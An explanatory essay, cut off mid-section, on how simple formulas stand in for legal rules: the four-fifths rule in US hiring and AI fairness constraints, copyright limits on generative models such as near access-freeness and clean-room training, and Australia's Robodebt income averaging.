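In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies will "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

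The agencies called this a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that under the guidelines, the rule is not meant to resolve individual complaints. Under the same guidelines, a difference too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers of people.

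Employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 80 per cent. If a test had no adverse impact, they did not need a validity study to show that it predicted or represented performance on the job. These studies are expensive. For the type that compares test scores with later work, the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation. The ratio worked much like a safe harbour in dealings with the agencies, but not in court. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that it had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) a federal appeals court warned against treating it as generally decisive.

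### Where the ratio and the statistics disagree

Courts usually ask whether a difference in selection rates could have arisen by chance. One common test divides the difference by the amount of random variation to expect if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. By a common convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large in either direction less than 5 per cent of the time.

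| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) |
| Selected from group B | 27 of 60 (45%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Ratio of the rates | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Four-fifths rule | Flags it | Passes it |
| z | 1.8 | 14.2 |

For the small employer, p is 75/140, or 0.536, and the denominator is 0.085. Dividing 0.15 by 0.085 gives a z of about 1.8, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 per cent of the time. Selecting two more people from group B would have raised the ratio above 0.8. For the large employer, chance is not a credible explanation. It would have chosen 1,000 more people from group B if it had selected both groups at 60 per cent, but the four-fifths rule does not flag the gap.

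The rule is least reliable for very small numbers. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.67. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would instead have flagged it for adverse impact on men. Even if every applicant had the same 30 per cent chance of selection, the rule would flag such a firm, for one sex or the other, about three times in four.

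The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If 98 per cent of one group pass a drug test and 90 per cent of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the threshold. But members of the second group fail five times as often, which matters a great deal if people who fail lose their jobs.

Passing the four-fifths rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for a hiring practice to be lawful. Some practices that fail it are lawful, either because the disparity is due to chance or because the employer can justify it.

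### From guideline to model constraint

Developers of hiring software wanted a fairness condition that a program could calculate, and the ratio was convenient. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace what happened to it. They quote a definition from computer science under which a data set "has disparate impact" if

Pr(selected | minority) / Pr(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

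Popular fairness toolkits include this measure, so a developer can calculate it without reading any law. The developer can also make it a constraint by training several models and discarding those that fall below 0.8 or by penalising a model during training whenever its ratio drops too low.

Watkins and colleagues argue that this measure is neither the legal test nor the guideline. Enforcement agencies treated a failure under the guideline as a reason to look further, but under the measure it counts as a finding. The measure is also not tied to employment, so developers can apply it to loans or school places, though US fair-lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule.

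The definition also changed which groups are compared. The guideline compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while the definition compares a single minority with the majority. Suppose an employer selects 60 per cent of the majority, 60 of 100 applicants from one minority and 20 of 50 from another. The second minority's rate is 40 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.67, and the guideline flags it. If the software combines the minorities, their joint rate is 53 per cent and the ratio is 0.89, so the model passes. The definition also never flags a disadvantage to the majority, although Title VII protects everyone.

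Even a correct version of the ratio would cover only part of the first legal step. Lawyers have to choose the right comparison, then show that the practice caused the difference. For a claim about women firefighters in Brooklyn, they might compare the workforce with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and courts have rejected claims because the comparison group was too broad. The later steps deal with job-relatedness and alternatives, and the ratio doesn't measure either.

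### Meeting the ratio without being fair

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. A model trained mostly on men's careers correctly identifies and selects all 50 qualified men. It cannot distinguish qualified women from unqualified ones, so the developer makes it select 42 women at random to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 42/50, or 0.84. But a qualified man is certain to advance, while a qualified woman has a 42 per cent chance, the same as an unqualified woman.

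Comparing selection rates among qualified applicants only would expose this problem. But that requires knowing who is qualified, and employers usually learn how well people perform only after hiring them. The result also depends on how qualification is judged. If past managers underrated women, a measure based on their ratings will repeat the error.

An employer can also improve the ratio by changing who applies. In the small employer's case above, suppose a discouraging job advertisement keeps away ten members of group B whom the employer would have rejected anyway. It still selects 27 people from group B, but from 50 applicants instead of 60, so the group's selection rate rises to 54 per cent and the ratio to 0.9. Recruiting more people from group B can lower the ratio. If the employer instead attracts 30 more applicants from the group and selects 12 of them, it chooses 39 people rather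 than 27, but the ratio falls to 0.72. The guidelines allow for both effects, but a constraint that contains only the ratio does not.

Raghavan and Kim also distinguish between judging a past practice and designing a new one. A court works with the records an employer has, and a comparison of selection rates may be the best evidence available. A developer can run tests that are impossible afterwards, such as checking whether a model's scores predict performance equally well for each group. Relying only on the ratio of selection rates would leave out these tests. Raghavan and Kim would still compare selection rates, but alongside other tests before anyone uses the model.

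A developer can break the law by the way they meet the constraint. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded promotion exam results because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. A developer who gives each race a different passing score to reach a ratio of 0.8 faces the same objection, and a low ratio alone would be a weak defence.

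### The ratio as a cheap screen

The best defence of the four-fifths rule is that it works as the screening test it was designed to be. In a revised version of the earlier paper, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to California guidance from 1972. According to an account from a meeting of the drafters, they wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not carry one out. Some favoured a threshold of 70 per cent and others 90, so they settled on 80. Staff would apply a significance test only to employers who fell below that threshold. Federal agencies had a similar need. In 1978 the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and had to decide which to pursue.

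An official needs only four counts and a calculator to apply the rule, and an employer can apply it in advance. When the rule wrongly flags a lawful practice, the first consequence is a closer look, which does far less harm than a wrong verdict. The rule also measures how large a difference is, which a significance test does not. If an employer selects 50 per cent of 100,000 men and 49 per cent of 100,000 women, z is about 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the ratio is 0.98 and few people would make this case their priority. Besides statistical significance, some courts consider whether a difference is large enough to matter, and they sometimes use the four-fifths ratio to judge this.

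This defence is weaker for employers that pass the four-fifths test. Under the California procedure, a ratio above 0.8 ended the inquiry, so the large employer with a z of 14 would have escaped attention. That may have been acceptable when statistical work was scarce, but any spreadsheet can now calculate z. An agency could flag a practice if either the ratio is low or the difference is statistically significant, then set aside cases where the sample is too small or the gap too slight to matter. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a guidance document without the force of law, treated the ratio as a rule of thumb that does not replace a significance test.

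### New York City's bias audits

New York City built a disclosure law around the same ratio. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by that of the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although potential claimants could use that figure as evidence.

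When a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent and nearly all of them are men. A published audit may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so its ratios may not describe any one employer's applicants.

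Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers in *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has ignored the law. Employers with poor ratios also have the most reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published audits are probably not representative.

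Official enforcement has also been weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule against disparate impact, which the four-fifths ratio was meant to serve. The main steps appear in Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* and National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

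| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to scale back disparate-impact enforcement |
| September 2025 | The EEOC's target date for closing most cases that allege only disparate impact |
| June 2026 | The Justice Department declares the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional |
| July 2026 | The federal personnel office removes the guidelines from civil-service rules |
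| October 2026 | The Labor Department's version of the guidelines lapses |
| October 2026 | The EEOC sends a rule rescinding most of its own version for White House review |

The EEOC planned to issue its rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Until it takes effect, the 1978 guidelines remain in place for private employers.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, gives the legal reasoning in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the Constitution does not allow the government to encourage. To avoid this conflict, it reads Title VII as a means of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On this reading, the three steps remain but become much harder for the person suing. An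 employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. A proposed alternative must work just as well and cost no more.

*Griggs* is the main obstacle to this reading, because the Court held Duke Power liable despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the facts suggested a serious risk of such intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The office's opinion does not bind judges or private claimants, and only Congress can amend the statute.

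Workers can therefore still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, and several states are strengthening their own rules. New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact regulations that cover automated hiring tools. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from June 2027 its human-rights law will cover disparate impact in employment more broadly. Employers lose the federal instructions for proving that a test is job-related but still have to prove it when someone sues.

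### When the target rule changes

A hiring model with a built-in limit of 0.8 will keep applying it even if the guidelines are changed or withdrawn. Vendors' audit reports and contracts may also cite the guidelines. Someone has to notice the change and decide whether the limit still serves a purpose.

If the underlying legal rule changes, a precaution can become a violation. If Title VII prohibits unjustified effects, a developer who adjusts a model to raise its ratio reduces legal risk, provided the method avoids the problem in *Ricci*. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts agreed, the same adjustment would be evidence against the employer. A developer would be safer choosing a model because it predicts job performance better and recording the evidence for that choice, since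 job-relatedness matters under both readings of the statute.

The statistics also remain useful under the new policy. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that federal agencies now request such data to look for intentional discrimination, and that an unexplained gap between groups can be circumstantial evidence of it. An employer that stops calculating selection rates because the guidelines are going away may therefore not learn of a disparity in its records until an agency or a claimant finds it.

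Those records may become scarcer. The EEOC has proposed ending the guidelines' requirement to keep data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. In November 2026 it sent the White House a rule abolishing the annual workforce reports that large employers have filed for nearly 60 years, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). Some states will still require demographic reports. Elsewhere, an employer that no longer records applicants' race or sex cannot calculate the ratio or z, and a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove the first step of a disparate-impact case.

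## Copyright: limits on how closely a model may copy

Computer scientists have adapted the idea behind differential privacy to copyright by limiting how much one book, song or picture can affect what a generative model produces. Copyright law forbids copying protected expression without permission. In the United States, a copyright owner who sues has to prove access and substantial similarity. Access means that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work, and substantial similarity is judged between the alleged copy and the original parts of the work. Similarity alone is not enough, because two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's copyright.

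No program can calculate substantial similarity as a court would decide it. The tests vary between courts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) quotes one that depends on whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find two works similar in "total concept and feel". The court also has to disregard what copyright does not protect, such as ideas, facts and methods. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a film that reused much of a play's story, in which a Jewish and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry and the families make peace. The court allowed this because the film had taken only general ideas.

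Access is also hard to establish, even though the developer has the training data, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. For example, Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce protected features of the photograph even if the photograph wasn't in its training data. To compute access, a developer would need a record of which works derive from which, and nobody has one for the whole internet.

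### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, avoid having to define similarity. They compare the model that people use with one that could not have copied the work. For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. The deployed model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

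p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

The deployed model is then at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. The same limit holds for any set of outputs, including the set of all outputs that a court would find substantially similar to C, even though nobody can list them.

Suppose the safe model has a probability of 2^−100 of producing something substantially similar to a particular song lyric. If k is 20, the deployed model's probability is at most 2^20 × 2^−100 = 2^−80, or about one in 10^24. The increase by a factor of 2^20, roughly a million, is harmless here because a model that has never seen a long text is so unlikely to write it. For a very short poem that the safe model would produce with probability 2^−20, the same k gives a limit of 1, which provides no protection. Vyas and colleagues say the acceptable k depends on the type of work and leave the choice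 to others.

The limit applies only to a model's outputs, so a model that stored its entire training set could still be near access-free, though it would violate differential privacy. Under the definition, a model may also print protected text that a user pastes into the prompt, since the safe model would print it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software.

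### Combining two models

Training a separate model to exclude each protected work would take as many models as there are works, so Vyas and colleagues train only two. They split the training data in half, train one model on each half, and assume that each protected work appears in only one half. At least one model has then never seen a given work and can serve as the safe model for it.

The method combines the two models by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each output and scaling the results up so that they add to 1. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. The first model has memorised a poem from its half of the data, and the second has memorised a song from the other half.

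| Answer | First model | Second model | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
| Song | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
| New text A | 30% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| New text B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The smaller values add up to about 40 per cent, so the scaling multiplies each by 2.5. The combined model is therefore at most 2.5 times as likely as either original model to give any answer, and k is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3. The more the two models agree, the smaller k is.

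If a work appears in at most m items of the training data, the developer can split the data into m + 1 parts so that at least one part does not contain the work. But a famous poem may appear on thousands of websites, and a model trained on a thousandth of the data would perform poorly.

A large model has too many possible outputs to scale them all, so Vyas and colleagues also offer a version that works by rejection. An ordinary model trained on all the data generates an answer, and a program calculates how much more likely the answer is under that model than under each safe model. If any ratio is above a threshold, the program discards the answer and the model generates another. The resulting k is the threshold plus an amount that grows with the share of answers discarded.

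They tested this version on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small pictures. To represent copyrighted works, they added many copies of two other pictures, making up about 2 per cent of the data, and put the copies of each in a different half of the data. The ordinary model reproduced both pictures. With a threshold of 500, the program discarded 3.5 per cent of the images, and none of 2,000 samples from the protected model copied either picture. They estimate that the safe model would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of about 2^−7680, so even with k at about 501, which looks like a weak guarantee, the protected model's probability of doing so is below 2^−7000. This estimate covers only exact copies, though a court would also count close ones.

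They also combined pairs of small language models, each trained on half of a collection of web text. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. For the larger pair, the average k per token (a word or part of a word) was only 7 per cent of a token's average unpredictability. If every token matched these averages, the chance of copying a passage would shrink exponentially with its length. But the two models' predictions differ most on memorised passages, so an average over ordinary text is a poor guide to them. The researchers did not measure copying in this experiment.

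### Lawful and indirect copying

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright cannot be reduced to a guarantee modelled on privacy. Copyright law encourages authors to draw on earlier works and forbids only some kinds of copying. They conclude that a limit on influence would forbid some lawful uses of earlier works and permit some unlawful copying.

The constraint forbids some lawful copying. People may reproduce works whose copyright has expired, reuse facts and methods, and copy insignificant amounts. US law also allows "fair use", which courts decide by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the rap group 2 Live Crew, which had used lyrics and music from "Oh, Pretty Woman" in a parody. A model that had never encountered the song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a small k would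 block it.

A developer could train the safe model for the song on the song itself, so that it could write parodies. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this does not solve the problem, because the deployed model must also stay close to the safe models for all other works. If one of those was not trained on the song, it will assign the parody a low probability, and the limit will still block the parody.

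The limit forbids too little because it misses indirect copying. If Goldsmith's photograph is in one half of the data and Warhol's portraits are in the other, both models have learned from her work and neither is safe. Removing duplicates would not help, because the portraits do not duplicate the photograph. Adaptations and close paraphrases cause the same problem, since they can contain protected expression without repeating any of the original's sentences.

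Vyas and colleagues expected some of these objections. They want models to learn ideas from protected works, and they deliberately left out fair use, which makes their definition stricter than the law. Cohen accepts that no formula captures copyright but replies that nobody is proposing to replace the law with one. He wants a sufficient condition, as in the theorem about student privacy, so he accepts that it may forbid some lawful outputs. This answers the objection about parody in principle, though a model that obeys the limit still could not produce those parodies. The objection about indirect copying remains, and Cohen agrees that any adequate definition must address it.

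Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use computation to help judges apply the existing standard. For example, a program could measure how common an element is among existing works, as evidence of how original it is.

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann raise a different legal objection, which is that a developer whose model reproduces a protected work cannot defend itself by showing that it might have copied the same thing from somewhere else. Cohen agrees and adds that the deployed model did have access to the work. In his view, near access-freeness protects a developer only by making substantially similar outputs rare.

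### Copying that satisfies the limit

Cohen also proves that a model can satisfy the limit and still output its training data. One weakness is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose k is 20 and the safe model answers every prompt with 20 random bits. The deployed model could answer prompt 1 with the first 20 bits of its training data, prompt 2 with the next 20, and so on. Each answer is 2^20 times as likely as under the safe model, so the deployed model is near access-free. A user who sends 200,000 prompts gets 4 million bits, enough for a book of 500,000 characters.

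Combining two models has another weakness. Suppose a user describes the ideas of the poem in the table without quoting it. The first model always responds with the poem, while the second has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing it. The smaller of the two probabilities is then one in a trillion for the poem and zero for everything else, so once these values are scaled to sum to one, the combined model produces the poem every time. The theorem still holds, but k for this prompt is about 40, which is too large to offer any protection.

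Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if it lets people copy works when they know only the works' unprotected ideas. He designed his examples to break the definition of near access-freeness, and he accepts that it may still be useful in many natural settings. But he cites an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model with a similar safeguard. When they prompted the model with the original caption of a training picture, it copied the picture 0.40 per cent of the time. When they repeated the prompt and kept the closest result, the rate rose to 13.64 per cent. Cohen regards this as good evidence of a weakness, though not conclusive, because they had altered the rejection rule.

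### Clean-room protection

No model can prevent copying by someone determined to copy, so Cohen's own definition requires a model to protect only "blameless" users, who do nothing to cause the copying. He borrows the idea of a clean room from reverse engineering. In a clean room, a team builds a compatible product from a description of what the original does. The team never sees the original, so any similarity is a coincidence.

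A user is blameless at level β if, for every protected work, their chance of copying it would be at most β with a model trained on the same data minus that work and everything derived from it. A training method is clean if every such user has at most a small chance κ of copying any protected work with the model trained on the full data. Both probabilities cover everything the user does, including repeated prompts and later edits, so the limit κ still holds for a blameless user who sends 200,000 prompts.

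Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if the data set is "golden", meaning that no protected work underlies more than one item in it. A golden data set could include the cover of the album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. If ε is the privacy loss and N is the number of protected works behind the data, the guarantee is roughly

κ ≈ e^ε × N × β

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the real risk can be about 30 million times β. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the real risk is at most about 3 per cent, which might be acceptable for a wedding speech but not for a novel. At one in a million, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit on the risk. Cohen's own examples are more optimistic than his formula supports. However, he expects that further assumptions could reduce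 the factor N, since most protected works have nothing in common with what a given user is writing.

The conditions are hard to meet. Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden data set large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. He thinks a set of tens of thousands of items is feasible, which is enough to adapt an existing model, but the guarantee would not cover text that model had already memorised. Nobody can check whether users are blameless, and Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know. US law also generally holds copiers liable without fault, so even a blameless user might have to pay. Cohen therefore proposes that providers pay whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can check.

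### De-duplication and output filters

Two constraints that are easier to apply are de-duplication, which removes repeated items before training, and output filters, which block answers that match a protected text for more than a set length. Neither is sufficient. Vyas and colleagues summarise earlier research that found de-duplication greatly reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it, and that larger models memorise more even when they see each item only once. A filter for exact matches misses a copy with a few changed words in each sentence. It can also block lawful quotation, such as a passage in a book review.

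An output filter needs a minimum match length. Researchers use a related minimum to decide whether a match shows that a model has memorised a text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can be common phrases or echoes of the prompt. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that some models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. Cooper criticises the study for counting matches as short as five words and for pooling 100 attempts at each passage, which meant comparing the book with about a hundred times as much generated text. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, some hundreds of words long, as genuine copying.

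This convention would not work as a legal threshold, because a much shorter phrase can be the heart of a work. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of "E.T. Phone Home". Users can also assemble a long text from short pieces. Authors made this argument against Google's book search, which displays snippets of scanned books. The court rejected it because Google had limited the number of snippets and blocked some pages. A filter that checks each answer separately does not limit how much text a user can collect in total.

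Models memorise some books far more than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. An average over all books would therefore hide the works most at risk.

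Commercial systems add safeguards against copying, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four such systems in 2025, though most attempts yielded little.

### What the courts treat as decisive

In June 2025, two California judges ruled that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court found that training served a new purpose. It also found that training did not produce infringing substitutes for the books, as Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains. The judge refused to excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the company settled those claims for $1.5 billion. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the settlement leaves authors free to sue over outputs.

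In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost because they had no meaningful evidence that the model would flood the market for their books. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the judge limited his ruling to the thirteen authors and warned that copying books to train a model would often be illegal. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors in both cases failed to show that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

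German courts have dealt with memorised works more directly. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by Germany's music-rights organisation, the court held that text memorised inside a model can be an infringing copy, as can the text the model outputs. The case was under appeal in January 2026.

GEMA also won most of its claims in Munich against Suno, a music generator, over six well-known songs. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about its melody, and the generator still reproduced recognisable elements of the music. Suno blamed the users' prompts, but the court called them simple and open-ended and held the company responsible because it had chosen the training data and the model's design. The court distinguished the two California cases because users there could obtain none of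 the works, or no substantial part of them, from the outputs.

The clean-room definition would probably assign blame in the same way. A user who gives the lyrics to a model that has never encountered the melody is very unlikely to get the melody back, so the user is not to blame for any copying of the music.

A developer can also lose a copyright case without reproducing anything for its users. In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search engine. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that ROSS never showed the summaries to its users, so an output filter would have found nothing to block. ROSS lost mainly because its product served the same purpose as Westlaw and harmed the market for licensing the summaries as training data. The court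 distinguished ROSS's search engine from generative models. In early November 2026, OpenAI's request for a ruling that its training was fair use was still pending in New York.

| Question before the court | Cases | Constraints that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer obtain the works lawfully? | *Bartz* | None of those above |
| Do the outputs reproduce the works? | Both GEMA cases | Output filters, near access-freeness, clean-room training |
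| Does the model contain the works? | Both GEMA cases | De-duplication in part, differentially private training on golden data |
| Does the product harm the market for the works? | *Kadrey*, ROSS | None, except where the harm comes from copies in the outputs |

Near access-freeness offers no defence on the third question, because it allows a model to contain its whole training set. If higher courts accept the German view, such a model could infringe however small k is. Output filters have the same limitation, and they are easy to remove from a model that people can download and run. Cooper and colleagues note that US courts could order the destruction of an infringing model, as they have with bootleg DVDs. Developers who publish their models therefore have particular reason to prevent memorisation during training.

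## Welfare debts in Australia: income averaging

A developer that relies on a weak copyright constraint bears much of the risk itself, because copyright owners can sue it. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a formula that was a weak substitute for its own welfare law, and the people it assessed this way paid for the errors.

Unemployment, student and parenting benefits in Australia depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. This rule comes from the Social Security Act 1991 and is meant to support people when they need help. In the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used a simpler calculation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the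 person had declared for a fortnight on benefit, the department inferred that the person had under-reported. It then demanded part of the benefit back unless the person proved otherwise.

### When averaging gives the right answer

Averaging agrees with the target rule if income does not vary over the year. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit. The yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

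Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The person was entitled to A$500 and received it, so they owe nothing. But someone earning A$1,000 would have been entitled to only A$50, so the formula calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. With the 10 per cent penalty that the department routinely added, the bill comes to A$6,435.

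The false debt grows with the variation in income. In each row below, the person earns A$26,000 over the year, claims benefit only in the second half and declares every dollar.

| Earnings per fortnight, first half | Earnings per fortnight, second half | Correct benefit | Benefit based on the average | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$50 | A$0 |
| A$1,200 | A$800 | A$150 | A$50 | A$1,300 |
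| A$1,500 | A$500 | A$300 | A$50 | A$3,250 |
| A$1,800 | A$200 | A$450 | A$50 | A$5,200 |
| A$2,000 | A$0 | A$500 | A$50 | A$5,850 |

For each dollar that a person's actual fortnightly earnings fall below the average, the false debt for that fortnight rises by 50 cents. Earnings below A$100 add nothing further, because a person earning A$100 is already entitled to the full benefit.

Averaging also misses real overpayments. If someone on benefits all year hides two fortnights of work that paid A$1,300 each, they receive A$1,000 too much. But their average income is A$100 a fortnight, which does not reduce the benefit, so the formula shows no debt.

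The department did not always average over the full year. If an employer had reported that the job in the first example lasted only until the middle of the year, the system could have spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, and many gave none.

### Why the assumption fails for people on benefits

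People with steady, adequate wages seldom claim benefits, and many people claim because their income has just fallen. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the official inquiry into the scheme, reports on the tax and welfare policy website Austaxpolicy that few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the financial year. The share was fewer than 3 per cent for youth payments, about 5 per cent for the main unemployment benefit and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

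Government policy had encouraged this variation. Whiteford notes that Parliament had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take casual and part-time work.

The department made matters worse by looking for people whose tax records did not match their declarations. This search flagged honest people who had worked for half the year, but not those with stable incomes. The honest people it selected were therefore mostly those for whom averaging gives the wrong answer.

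### What automation removed

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its files with tax records. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, required employers to provide detailed pay records. Officers used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it reflected their actual income.

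Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. It sent recipients a letter with the employer's figure and told them to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not provide acceptable evidence, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt.

This shifted the burden of proof onto the person accused of owing money. Previously, the department had no basis for a debt if nobody could find out what a person had earned in a given fortnight, but now that lack of evidence led to a debt. Some recipients needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for six months, and some employers had closed. Letters to former recipients went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left out the telephone number of the division handling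 the reviews.

Even a truthful reply could create a debt. The letter asked recipients to confirm the income their employer had reported, and many did so because it was correct for the year. Nobody had warned them that the system would spread it over fortnights when they had not worked.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that the department should have expected 60 per cent of its planned reviews, or about 520,000, to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

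### The legal advice

The case for any substitute depends first on whether it rests on an acceptable reading of the law. In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. But the submission that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging, and it claimed that how the government assessed income would not change. Cabinet's budget committee approved the submission on 25 March.

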